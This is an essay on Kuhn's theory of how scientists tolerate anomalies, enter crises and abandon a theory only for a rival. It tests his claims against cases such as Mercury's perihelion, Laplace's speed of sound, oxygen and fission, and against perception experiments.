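# Anomaly, crisis and the need for a rival theory in Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions

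## What did Kuhn mean by a paradigm, an anomaly and a crisis?

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) trained as a physicist at Harvard before becoming a historian and philosopher of science. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) soon reached readers far outside philosophy. In it he claimed that scientists put up with known failures of an accepted theory, that such failures sometimes build up into a crisis, and that even then scientists give the theory up only when another is ready to take its place. If Kuhn is right, exposing a false theory depends on both the evidence and which other theories people have thought of by the time the evidence comes in. In a Postscript to the second edition (1970), Kuhn clarified his central term, "paradigm".

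Kuhn's account grew out of an undergraduate science course built on historical cases, which Harvard's president, James Conant, invited him to help prepare in 1947. Kuhn found Aristotle's writings on motion baffling until he stopped reading them with Newton's assumptions in mind. By 1951, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, he was disputing in public lectures the familiar story that Galileo rejected Aristotle's physics because of his own experiments. Kuhn argued that the experimental evidence was necessary but not sufficient, and that Galileo rejected the Aristotelian system as a whole, including its logic.

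### The view that Kuhn opposed

On the picture that Kuhn attacked, a scientist derives a prediction from a theory, compares it with nature, and drops the theory if the prediction fails. The philosopher Karl Popper gave this picture its best-known form. He denied that any procedure can verify a theory and put the weight on falsification, meaning a test whose negative outcome obliges scientists to reject the theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* puts his position, a single anomalous result is enough, provided that others can reproduce it. With T for the theory and O for the predicted observation, the reasoning is short:

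- If T is true, then O will occur.
- O does not occur.
- Therefore T is false.

This is the simple form of falsification, cruder than the versions Popper and the philosopher Imre Lakatos defended in their replies to Kuhn.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had identified a difficulty with it in 1906. Nobody derives a prediction from a theory alone. An astronomer who predicts where a planet will appear relies on Newton's laws, but also on assumptions about how the telescope bends light, which other bodies are pulling on the planet, and whether the arithmetic is correct. These are auxiliary assumptions, that is, anything besides the theory that the derivation needs. Written out with the auxiliaries A₁ to Aₙ, the argument supports a weaker conclusion:

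- If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O will occur.
- O does not occur.
- Therefore at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Kuhn gives an example in the chapter *The Response to Crisis*. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, mathematicians could derive only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth). Some proposed changing Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law, so anyone who had applied simple falsification in 1740 would have wrongly rejected the law itself.

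Duhem's point concerns what a failed prediction entitles someone to infer. It leaves scientists latitude in how to respond, and Kuhn thought that scientific communities nearly always use that latitude to protect the theory.

### From normal science to revolution

Kuhn's sequence starts before a science has any paradigm, when competing schools dispute the fundamentals of the field and collect facts more or less at random. Electrical research was in this state in the early eighteenth century. Some researchers thought attraction was basic and repulsion was a side effect, some thought the two were equally basic, and some thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors. Each school had trouble explaining effects that another could explain. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn credits Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors with the theory that ended the dispute,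 because it explained nearly all the effects about equally well.

In his preface Kuhn defines *paradigms* as "universally recognized scientific achievements" that for a time supply a community with model problems and solutions. His examples include Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions and Maxwell's mathematical treatment of the electromagnetic field. He also used the word more loosely, which the philosopher Margaret Masterman criticized, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two senses. In the narrow sense a paradigm is the model solution itself. In the wide sense it is everything the community shares and works from, including its theory, model solutions, instruments and standards. Kuhn in 1970 called this a "disciplinary matrix". The wide sense is the useful one for understanding how theories fall. A community that gives up a paradigm in this sense loses much of its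 working method as well as its theory.

*Normal science* is research in which scientists take the paradigm for granted and solve the problems it raises. They measure quantities that are important in the theory, improve the match between its predictions and their observations, and extend it to cases that its inventors did not address. Kuhn compares a paradigm to a judicial decision in the common law, which later judges apply and refine under new conditions. He thought most scientists spend their whole careers on this work.

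Kuhn calls the problems of normal science *puzzles*, by analogy with jigsaws and crosswords. A puzzle has an assured solution, and rules limit what counts as solving it. Pieces drawn at random from two jigsaw boxes do not make a puzzle, because they may not fit together. In research, a puzzle is a mismatch or gap that scientists expect to resolve within the paradigm. Because they are sure that a solution exists, failure to find it discredits the scientist rather than the theory. Kuhn cites the proverb that it is a poor carpenter who blames his tools.

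An *anomaly* is a result that violates the expectations a paradigm creates and that scientists struggle to reconcile with it. One of Kuhn's examples in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* is Wilhelm Roentgen's discovery of X-rays. As the story is usually told, Roentgen saw a screen glow at some distance from his shielded cathode-ray apparatus one evening in 1895. The glow was odd only to someone who knew what the apparatus ought to do, and Roentgen needed seven more weeks of work to establish that he had found a new kind of ray. Kuhn concluded that anomalies appear only against the background of a paradigm, and that a more precise paradigm makes them easier to detect.

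One of Kuhn's examples, eighteenth-century chemistry, illustrates the remaining steps. Chemists held that bodies burn because they contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes in combustion. They also knew that some metals gain weight when roasted, which is strange if something is leaving them. For a long time this troubled few people, because wood and most other natural bodies lose weight in the fire, and chemists did not always treat weight as a measure of how much matter a body contains. Then they began to use the balance more, learned to trap the gases that reactions give off, and absorbed Newton's theory of gravitation, which implies that more weight means more matter. They found more and more cases of weight gain, but they kept the phlogiston theory and adjusted it. Some suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, others that particles of fire enter the metal as the phlogiston leaves.

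For Kuhn, a *crisis* is a period in which a community loses confidence that its paradigm can solve its own important problems. A typical symptom is that versions of the theory multiply. Kuhn reports that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases. Scientists in a crisis still use the paradigm, but they no longer agree on what it is, and they begin to doubt even solutions that used to be standard. They rarely put their loss of confidence on record, but Wolfgang Pauli told a friend, in the months before Werner Heisenberg's first paper on the new quantum mechanics, that physics was too difficult for him and that he wished he had been a movie comedian.

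In a crisis, scientists turn to what Kuhn calls *extraordinary research*. They push the old rules harder to find out exactly where they break down, and look for ways to make the breakdown more striking. They try experiments without knowing what to expect, propose speculative theories that they can easily give up, and often turn to philosophy and thought experiments, which most of them otherwise avoid. Kuhn allowed for three outcomes. Scientists may solve the problem through normal science after all, label it and leave it to a later generation with better tools, or produce a new candidate for paradigm. In chemistry, Antoine Lavoisier produced the new candidate. He had recorded his conviction that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere in a sealed note of 1772. By 1777 he had concluded that a gas Joseph Priestley had collected from heated red oxide of mercury was a distinct constituent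 of air, later known as oxygen. According to Kuhn, few of Lavoisier's contemporaries took more than a decade to decide that his theory fitted the facts better, though Priestley never accepted it.

A *scientific revolution* is an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one in whole or in part. It need not be large. X-rays were revolutionary for physicists working with cathode-ray tubes, who had to shield their equipment and repeat earlier experiments. Astronomers could accept them as one more kind of radiation.

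Kuhn also held that the paradigms on either side of a revolution are *incommensurable*, meaning that they lack a fully shared vocabulary and set of standards. The standards differ because the two sides disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it left the cause of gravitational attraction unexplained. Once physicists had accepted it, they stopped asking for the cause. The vocabulary differs because the same term can change its meaning, as "mass" did between Newton and Einstein. If the laws of relativity are restricted to speeds that are small compared with that of light, one can derive statements that look exactly like Newton's laws, and many philosophers inferred that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's. Kuhn objected that the symbol for mass in the derived statements still stands for Einstein's mass, which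 is convertible with energy, whereas Newton's mass is conserved. He went further and wrote that scientists in competing paradigms practise in "different worlds", a phrase he admitted he could not explain. The milder reading, on which comparison is partial and open to dispute, fits the chemists better, since they did compare the two theories and most of them reached the same verdict.

### Puzzles and counterinstances

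A *counterinstance* is a result treated as evidence that the theory itself is false. Simple falsification assumes that such results exist and that scientists can recognise them on sight. Kuhn argued against this in three steps in *The Response to Crisis*.

A paradigm that still supports research always has some unresolved problems, including mismatches with observation. Franklin's theory of electricity won out over its rivals, but it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. The few theories that seemed to resolve all their problems, such as geometric optics, soon stopped yielding research problems and became tools for engineers.

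However, nothing in a mismatch itself determines whether it is a puzzle or a counterinstance. Lavoisier saw a counterinstance where Priestley saw a puzzle that he had solved within the phlogiston theory. Einstein saw counterinstances where Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald saw puzzles in working out the theories of Newton and Maxwell. Copernicus likewise saw counterinstances where most of Ptolemy's other successors saw puzzles. In each case, both sides had much the same observations.

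Kuhn concluded that if a mismatch is enough to make a counterinstance, all theories face counterinstances at all times, and otherwise no theory ever faces one. In the first case, a consistent falsificationist would have to reject every theory ever proposed.

An obvious reply is that mismatches come in degrees. A large discrepancy that has survived decades of expert work, with few auxiliary assumptions left to blame, surely counts for more than a single recent odd reading. Kuhn anticipated this reply and said that Popper's followers would then need a criterion for the "degree of falsification", which he doubted they could supply. He had no such criterion himself, and thought there was probably no fully general answer to what makes an anomaly worth concerted scrutiny. But he did believe that scientists find some anomalies far more pressing than others, and that concession weakens the stark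 choice between rejecting all theories and rejecting none. He can still claim that the step from "we have not solved this" to "this shows that the theory is wrong" is a judgment, and that competent people with the same data can make it differently.

### Three claims that need separate tests

Readers often take Kuhn's sequence as one thesis. It contains at least three, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

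Kuhn claimed that scientists tolerate anomalies, but he stated a stronger and a weaker version of this claim without marking the difference. At the start of *The Response to Crisis* he wrote that scientists do not treat anomalies as counterinstances at all. A few pages later he discussed two long-standing discrepancies in Newtonian physics, in the speed of sound and the motion of Mercury, and wrote that scientists could recognise them as counterinstances and still set them aside for later work. The second version is easier to defend, since it requires only that scientists keep working with a theory that they know conflicts with some observations.

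Kuhn also claimed that crisis normally precedes revolution, though his wording varies here too. In discussing his main examples, he wrote that the new theory emerged only after a pronounced failure of normal problem-solving. Elsewhere he described the prerequisite for revolution as a "sense of malfunction that can lead to crisis", which is well short of a crisis. An episode in which a few specialists were uneasy but most of their colleagues were content would fit the weaker wording and count against the stronger.

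The last claim is that scientists reject a theory only in favour of another. This could be false even if scientists do tolerate anomalies, because they might tolerate them for a century and then abandon the theory with nothing to replace it. A *rival*, meaning a worked-out alternative theory that covers at least part of the same subject, might also displace a theory that nobody had thought to be in crisis. Kuhn made the claim because he thought the question of how well a single theory fits the facts has no precise answer, since all historically significant theories have fitted them "only more or less". He thought it made much better sense to ask which of two actual theories fits better. On his account, an anomaly can prompt people to look for competitors, and falsification comes later, when one of the competitors wins.

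He also defended the claim in a way that prevents historical evidence from refuting it. To reject one paradigm without substituting another, he wrote, is "to reject science itself", and those who do it have left the profession. Read this way, the claim is part of a definition of science. A chemist who had given up phlogiston in 1770 without a replacement would not refute it, since Kuhn could answer that this person was no longer doing chemistry. Kuhn anticipated this problem, and compared his generalisation to Newton's second law, which committed Newtonians treat almost as a truth of logic. Testing the claim against history therefore means setting the definition aside and asking whether a scientific community has ever stopped relying on an established theory, and gone on doing research in the same field, before it had a rival theory to work from.

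## Why do scientists keep a theory that has known failures?

Kuhn both explains and defends scientists' patience with a failing theory. He explains it by the way they work and train. Scientists doing normal science take the paradigm for granted, so they blame a colleague for a failure before they blame the theory. Training strengthens this habit. Students learn a theory together with textbook problems that it solves. Kuhn thought these problems are there to teach the method, though it is easy to mistake them for the evidence in the theory's favour. Students accept the theory on the authority of the teacher and the book, because they have no alternative to compare it with and lack the competence to judge one.

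Kuhn argued separately that scientists are right to wait, based on experience and on how much work it takes to replace a paradigm. There are always some discrepancies, and most are eventually resolved, often by work that nobody expected to help. A scientist who stopped to examine every one would seldom finish anything significant. Replacing a paradigm also means replacing its techniques and instruments. In the chapter after *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn compared this to retooling a factory, "an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it".

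The claim that most discrepancies are eventually resolved within the existing theory can be checked against history. Kuhn offered no count, but he pointed to three long-standing discrepancies in Newtonian physics. Two were resolved within that theory and one was not, and all three histories are less tidy than his short summaries suggest.

### The moon's perigee

The moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse, and because the sun also pulls on the moon, the ellipse slowly turns. The perigee goes once round the earth in about nine years. *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann, 2010) recounts that Clairaut kept getting a period of eighteen years when he calculated this motion from Newton's law. *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022), from IMCCE, the French institute for celestial mechanics, gives the calculated advance as 1°31′28″ for each circuit of the moon, half the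 true rate.

On 15 November 1747 Clairaut told a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences that Newton's law needed an extra term. The term would shrink faster with distance than the inverse square, so it would matter for the moon but almost vanish between the earth and the sun. (Bodenmann gives the term as 1/r³, while *A Letter from the Rev. Patrick Murdocke*, written in 1750, gives it as 1/r⁴.) Leonhard Euler, then in Berlin, replied that he too had found Newton's law insufficient, but that Clairaut's term would be far too large for Mercury, which is close to the sun. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, the third mathematician working on the problem, suggested that a magnetic force also acted on the moon.

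Clairaut withdrew his proposal on 17 May 1749. (Kuhn dates the solution to 1750.) Nobody could solve the equations for three mutually attracting bodies exactly, so mathematicians approximated and dropped the terms that looked too small to matter. Some of the terms Clairaut had dropped did matter, and when he restored them the inverse-square law gave the right motion. Euler checked this as a judge for a prize that the St Petersburg academy had offered on the question at his suggestion. In *Extract of a Letter from Professor Euler, of Berlin*, he admitted that he had always believed the theory disagreed with the moon's motion, and that Clairaut was right.

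Clairaut and Euler both thought for a time that Newton's law was wrong as it stood, which is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's statement that no one took the proposals to change it "very seriously". They kept working with the rest of Newton's theory, however, and the weaker form of Kuhn's claim requires only that. But patience alone did not remove the anomaly. According to the nineteenth-century historian William Whewell, Clairaut discovered that the original law was sufficient while he was working out the consequences of his amendment to it.

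### The speed of sound

Newton also calculated the speed of sound from the pressure and density of air. *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964) gives Newton's results as 968 feet per second in the first edition of the *Principia* (1687) and 979 in the second. John Flamsteed and Edmond Halley had meanwhile measured 1,142. To explain the difference, Newton supposed that particles of air are a tenth as wide as the distance between them and that sound crosses each particle instantly. This raised the calculated speed to 1,088, and he thought that water vapour might account for the rest.

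Later physicists dismissed this explanation and for a century found nothing better. Euler thought he had a correction in 1727, but in 1759 he conceded that nobody had discovered the cause. That year Joseph-Louis Lagrange redid the calculation without Newton's assumption about how the particles vibrate and got the same speed.

The mistake lay in an assumption about heat. Newton's calculation is correct only if air stays at one temperature as a sound wave passes. By 1802 Pierre-Simon Laplace had realised that it does not. The wave squeezes the air so quickly that the heat of compression has no time to escape, the warmed air pushes back harder, and the wave travels faster. With p for pressure and ρ for density, the two formulas are:

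- Newton: speed = √(p/ρ)
- Laplace: speed = √(γp/ρ)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm a quantity of air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. Its value is about 1.4, so Laplace's correction raises Newton's figure for the speed of sound by nearly a fifth.

Laplace had no measurement of γ. In 1811 the French academy announced a prize for measuring the specific heats of gases, a subject that interested chemists and designers of steam engines. Finn found no evidence that the prize had anything to do with the speed of sound. In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, read in December 1816, Laplace used the winners' data to calculate a speed of 345 metres per second. Newton's formula gave 282, and the measured speed was 337. The agreement was partly luck. Finn points out that the data contained an error of nearly ten per cent, and that Laplace had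 fitted his theory of heat to them. In 1823 Laplace used a more direct measurement of γ and got 337.7, against a new measured speed of 340.9.

Kuhn wrote that experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, unexpectedly resolved the discrepancy. The data did come from those experiments, but the idea came earlier, from a man who was trying to explain the speed of sound. Without that idea, nobody would have known that measurements of heat were relevant.

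### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and blamed the auxiliary assumption that astronomers already knew all the bodies pulling on the planet. He worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle saw Neptune within a degree of that position. Ridpath (2016), in *From the Editor*, calls this a "spectacular vindication of Newtonian dynamics" and introduces a history by William Sheehan and Tony Misch of what happened when Le Verrier turned to Mercury.

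Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, also moves slowly around the sun. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should move it by 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but it was moving 38 arcseconds more. Simon Newcomb repeated the work in 1882 and put the excess at 43. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, Le Verrier's colleagues welcomed the discrepancy because they expected it to lead to a discovery.

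Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter. A single planet would have to be about as massive as Mercury, and he doubted that eclipse observers could have missed anything so bright, so at first he preferred a ring of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had watched a spot cross the sun that March. Le Verrier visited and questioned him, was convinced, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan. According to National Geographic (2015), *The New York Times* hailed it as one of the great discoveries of the century.

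Astronomers looked for Vulcan at eclipse after eclipse. In 1878 James Watson and Lewis Swift each reported unidentified objects near the sun, but their positions did not match, and a rival of Watson's argued that he had seen two known stars. In 1908 cameras from the Lick Observatory in California recorded 300 stars around the eclipsed sun, and astronomers identified every one. The excess in Mercury's motion remained unexplained until November 1915, when Albert Einstein derived 43 arcseconds a century from his general theory of relativity, without an extra planet.

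Kuhn treated Mercury's motion as an anomaly that astronomers recognised and set aside, and he wrote that no one seriously questioned Newton's theory because of it. But astronomers spent fifty years investigating it on eclipse expeditions, which is hard to reconcile with setting it aside. At least one astronomer also seriously doubted the theory. In 1894 Asaph Hall, who had discovered the moons of Mars, proposed that gravity weakens with the 2.00000016th power of distance instead of the square. Kuhn's claim that Mercury played no part in creating the crisis from which relativity came is more defensible, although Sheehan and Misch quote a 1907 letter in which Einstein already hoped to explain the planet's motion.

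### Could anyone have told which anomaly was fatal?

An astronomer in 1859 could have learned little from the size of Mercury's discrepancy about how serious a problem it was for Newton's laws. The calculated motion of the moon's perigee had been wrong by a factor of two and the calculated speed of sound by more than a tenth, and the laws survived both. Mercury's excess motion was only about seven per cent of the motion caused by the other planets, or roughly a hundredth of a degree per century. The age of a discrepancy was no better a guide. The error in the speed of sound went unexplained for over a century, the one in the perigee for about sixty years, and Mercury's excess for fifty-six.

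The closest precedent for Mercury's unexplained motion was misleading. Thirteen years earlier, Le Verrier had trusted Newton's law of gravitation when he couldn't explain the motion of Uranus. He proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. Given what he knew, it was reasonable to try the same approach again.

Attempts to change the law could also mislead. Clairaut suspected the law in 1747, but the error was in his own approximation. Hall suspected it in 1894, when the law was in fact wrong, but his amendment failed for a similar reason to Clairaut's. Euler had objected that Clairaut's extra term, designed for the moon, would spoil the predictions for Mercury. Astronomers quickly saw that Hall's new exponent, which he had designed for Mercury, gave wrong predictions for the moon.

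However, suspicion of Newton's law could reasonably grow with time. By 1908, repeated searches had failed to find the hidden planet, the explanation with the best record. The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed instead that clouds of dust around the sun were responsible, which satisfied Newcomb that the law was safe. Someone could still have made a fair case that the law was in trouble, but could not have shown that the error was in the law rather than in the inventory of matter near the sun.

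### Kuhn's defence of resistance

Kuhn thought that resistance to change helps expose a theory's faults. He argued that resistance keeps scientists from being easily distracted and means that the anomalies that do bring change will penetrate existing knowledge "to the core".

The history of Mercury is good evidence that trusting a theory helps scientists find its failures. Astronomers tested their tables of Mercury's motion against its transits across the sun. The tables for the transit of 1707 were wrong by a day, and those for 1753 by many hours. In 1845 an observer in Cincinnati saw the planet touch the sun's disc within 16 seconds of the time Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier was still so dissatisfied that he stopped the printing of his tables, and he later spent another ten years on the problem. Astronomers whose predictions were off by hours could not have detected an excess of 43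 arcseconds a century in Mercury's precession. It was found because several generations had trusted Newton's law enough to work out its consequences in detail, and their work gave Einstein a precise figure to explain.

The result here came from persistent calculation and observation, however, and a community can tolerate an anomaly without doing either. Kuhn's argument supports keeping a theory only if scientists keep working to resolve its anomalies.

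### Patience and stubbornness

One objection is that people who hold a false theory can give the same reasons for waiting. Ptolemy's successors could always remove a given discrepancy by adjusting his system of circles. Kuhn reports that each correction was likely to produce an error elsewhere, and that it took until the sixteenth century for many of the best astronomers to recognise that the system was failing.

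Patience with an accepted theory can also keep scientists from considering a better idea. In the seventeenth century, several investigators concluded that roasted metals take something up from the air, because the metals gain weight. Most chemists saw no need for this conclusion, and Lavoisier revived it only about a hundred years later. Kuhn replies that scientists pay little attention to an idea until it bears on a problem they recognise as serious. This is a fair defence of the Greeks who ignored Aristarchus's sun-centred system, which had no advantage they could observe. It is a weaker defence of the chemists, who knew about the weight gain. The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend went further and attacked the patience itself as dogmatism.

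The argument that most anomalies are eventually resolved has a related flaw. If a community counts every unsolved discrepancy as pending, it will record successes but never failures, so its experience will always support waiting longer.

Better evidence comes from testing the repairs themselves. Le Verrier's repair for Uranus predicted the position of an unseen planet, and Galle found it there. Laplace's repair depended on a property of air that others could measure without using sound. Newton closed the gap between the calculated and measured speeds of sound by assuming that air particles were a tenth as wide as their spacing, but he had no separate evidence for this. A repair that passes a test of its own is a reason to keep the theory. The case for waiting gets weaker if one repair after another fails such tests or fixes one error by causing another.

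It also matters whether people say in advance what would change their minds. Before the eclipse of 1905, the director of the Lick Observatory wrote that failing to find a planet would be almost as valuable as finding one, and he accepted the negative result when it came in 1908. Watson, by contrast, followed his disputed sighting by spending several thousand dollars of his own money on an underground telescope for finding Vulcan in daylight. His successor finished the telescope, but nobody ever saw a star through it.

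By these standards, astronomers had good reason by 1908 to give up Vulcan, but much less reason to give up Newton's law, which still worked almost everywhere else and had no worked-out competitor that gave the right figure for Mercury. We can use probability theory to state precisely how much the same 43 arcseconds change in weight as evidence when such a competitor arrives.

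## How does anyone notice that something is wrong?

Astronomers noticed Mercury's excess motion only because they had calculated how far the other planets should move its perihelion. Someone with vague expectations can fit almost any result to them. Kuhn wrote in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* that new kinds of fact ordinarily emerge only for a researcher "knowing with precision what he should expect".

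But precise expectations can also make failures hard to see. Researchers who know what to expect decide in advance which instruments to use, what to measure and which odd readings to blame on dirt or bad luck. Kuhn pointed out that anyone who chooses an apparatus and a way of using it assumes that only certain kinds of things will happen. Such assumptions are easy to overlook because nobody writes them down as part of the theory. He thought they had delayed the recognition of oxygen and nuclear fission, and had made the discovery of X-rays such a shock.

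### Three late discoveries

Until 1756, when Joseph Black showed that carbon dioxide consistently differs from ordinary air, most chemists believed that air was the only gas. If two samples behaved differently, they blamed impurities. The standard test for the "goodness" of air was to mix two volumes of the sample with one volume of nitric oxide, shake the mixture over water and measure the gas that remained. Nitric oxide combines with oxygen to form a gas that dissolves in water, so the volume shrinks. On Kuhn's account, chemists knew from experience that ordinary air would leave one volume, and that polluted air or any other gas would leave more.

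When Priestley and Lavoisier tested the gas from heated red oxide of mercury, each mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, as the standard test required. Each found a residue of about one volume, as with ordinary air, and concluded that the gas was a kind of air. Lavoisier reported early in 1775 that it was "air itself entire", only purer and easier to breathe. Both were misled because one volume of nitric oxide cannot use up two volumes of oxygen, so a lot of the oxygen stayed behind and passed for the usual residue. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that with four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing was left. Kuhn concluded that by trusting the test, Priestley had also committed himself to the view that no gas behaves as oxygen does.

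Priestley believed in phlogiston all his life, yet he could see that the gas now called oxygen was not ordinary air. He decided that it was air with less than its usual share of phlogiston. Lavoisier already doubted the phlogiston theory, and Kuhn thought this had prepared him to recognise the gas as a separate substance. Kuhn distinguished between recognising that something is there and recognising what it is. Priestley did the first without help from any other theory, but the second required an idea that conflicted with the phlogiston theory.

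Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, made oxygen before either of them, in experiments he had designed to remove phlogiston from heat. Even a false theory can evidently guide people to an anomaly. Kuhn also noted that several laboratories often make the same discovery at about the same time. He took this as a sign that normal research prepares the way for discoveries that nobody was aiming at.

Physicists had been producing X-rays for some time before Roentgen identified them. By the 1890s many European laboratories were running cathode-ray tubes, which must have given off X-rays as Roentgen's did. At least one investigator had already seen a screen glow without recognizing its significance. William Crookes found that his photographic plates had fogged for no obvious reason, and the physicist George Thomson later told Kuhn that this had led Crookes toward the discovery.

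No accepted theory ruled X-rays out, since physicists already recognised visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation. Lord Kelvin still called the announcement an elaborate hoax at first. Kuhn's explanation was that physicists had thought they knew everything relevant that their cathode-ray tubes did, and now had to accept that they had been overlooking something in their own laboratories.

Luck and temperament may have had a lot to do with why Roentgen followed up the glow when others had let similar signs pass. But he had also shielded his tube, so a glow across the room was clearly unexpected. A fogged photographic plate is less surprising, because plates fog for many ordinary reasons.

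Nuclear fission went unrecognised for almost five years. Researchers who bombarded uranium with neutrons expected to produce elements close to uranium in weight, so they chose chemical tests for heavy elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two German chemists, believed that one of their products was radium. To get the minute quantity out of solution, they added barium, which is chemically similar to radium, and made the two settle out together. They then could not separate them, because the radioactive product was itself barium, whose nucleus is only a little more than half as heavy as uranium's. The usual procedure had made the evidence easy to miss, since chemists expected to find the barium they had added.

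Hahn and Strassmann reluctantly published the result in 1939. They wrote that as chemists they ought to rename their products barium, lanthanum and cerium, but that as nuclear chemists with close ties to physics they could not bring themselves to contradict everything known in that field. They allowed that a series of "strange accidents" might have deceived them. They had noticed that something was wrong because they had a precise expectation from chemistry, that radium can be separated from barium. Their expectations from physics then stopped them from accepting the obvious explanation. They had no worked-out alternative to the accepted view of the nucleus when they noticed the problem.

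Kuhn thought research would be impossible without standard tests, so he did not conclude that scientists should abandon them. But his examples cannot show how often such tests conceal a problem, because they include only problems that somebody eventually noticed. Nobody has a list of those that went unnoticed.

### The playing cards

Kuhn thought that something similar might happen in perception, and he relied on a single experiment. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe using a tachistoscope, a device that displays an image for a precisely timed instant. Each student saw five cards in turn. Between one and four were trick cards with the colour of the suit reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts.

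The experimenters showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. After each exposure the student reported what they had seen, and the experimenters moved on to the next card once the student had named it correctly twice in a row. The students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised all the normal cards by 350 milliseconds, but they still failed to identify 10.3 per cent of the trick cards when given a full second.

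The students were confident in most of their mistakes. All but one of them at some point reported a trick card as an ordinary card, for example calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. Half of the students compromised on the colour of the red trick cards and saw purple, rusty black or black in red light. Sixteen became confused at some stage and could no longer name features they would normally have recognised instantly. Some students sensed that a card was wrong before they could say why. Six of them noticed that the symbols were upside down for the suit they thought they saw, and two of those six never identified the card.

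Students recognised trick cards much faster once they had seen one. A student whose first card was a trick card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it, and students who had seen only normal cards beforehand did no better. The time fell to 230 milliseconds after one trick card and to 84 after two or three. Bruner and Postman admitted that their design did not cleanly separate general practice from the expectation of further tricks, but practice alone is an unlikely explanation because practice with normal cards had not helped. Students who have learned that spades can be red have an alternative to the ordinary pack in mind, and they recognise the next trick card sooner. Students could still recognise their first trick card without that alternative in mind.

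Kuhn retold the experiment fairly accurately, with one exception. He wrote that the subjects who never identified a card often suffered acute distress, and he quoted one who no longer knew what a spade looked like and exclaimed "My God!" In the original paper, the student said this after a 300-millisecond exposure, well before the end of the run, and Bruner and Postman do not report that the student failed to identify the card.

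They do describe six very different failures. In each, the student gave the same type of wrong answer more than 50 times, practically the whole run of 51 showings. These students seem to have been confident throughout. If scientists can fail in the same way, a community might overlook an anomaly for a long time without any of the unease that Kuhn associated with crisis.

It is less clear why the trick cards were harder. Bruner and Postman thought people resist perceiving what they do not expect. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replication studies, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It classes the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings were "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

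Even if Bruner and Postman were right about their students, their findings may not apply to a scientific community. The students saw a card for at most a second at a time, and could not pick it up, measure it or ask a neighbour. Roentgen had seven weeks to investigate, and other physicists could repeat his experiments. A community also contains people with different training, who may expect different things. But scientists are worse off than the students in one respect, because the experimenters knew what was on each card and kept showing it, whereas scientists have nobody to tell them that they are wrong and should look again. Kuhn cautiously offered the experiment as a model of discovery "either as a metaphor or because it reflects the nature of the mind".

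### Once people have seen the result

A student who sees a red six of spades as a six of hearts has no anomaly to respond to. In 1993 the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer classified what people do at a later stage, when they have a result in front of them that conflicts with their theory. They listed seven responses:

- ignore the result
- reject it as mistaken or fraudulent
- declare that the theory does not cover it
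- set it aside for later
- reinterpret it so that it fits
- change a minor part of the theory
- change the theory itself

Several episodes in the history of science fit the list. Kelvin rejected X-rays as a hoax, and chemists who gave phlogiston a negative weight were adjusting their theory to keep it. Only the last response involves giving up the theory, which is one reason scientists can notice an anomaly decades before they abandon the theory.

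The psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s and found that more than half of the results surprised the researchers who had obtained them. The researchers usually suspected the method first, and began looking for a new explanation when the surprises kept coming. Much as Kuhn's account predicts, people with precise expectations noticed surprises readily but were slow to blame the theory. Dunbar's findings also show that we can learn little about laboratories from the card experiment, because researchers repeat their work and discuss it with colleagues who are looking for mistakes.

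### Does a hypothesis blind people to data?

More recent experiments have tested whether people miss a pattern because they are testing a hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, invented a dataset of the body mass index and one-day step count of 1,786 people. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in average steps, and to report anything else they could conclude. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving.

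Of the 19 students with a hypothesis, 14 missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without one. Yanai and Lercher wrote that students without a hypothesis were "almost *five* times more likely" to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The gorilla was found by 64 per cent of students without a hypothesis and 26 per cent of those with one, so the first proportion is about two and a half times the second.

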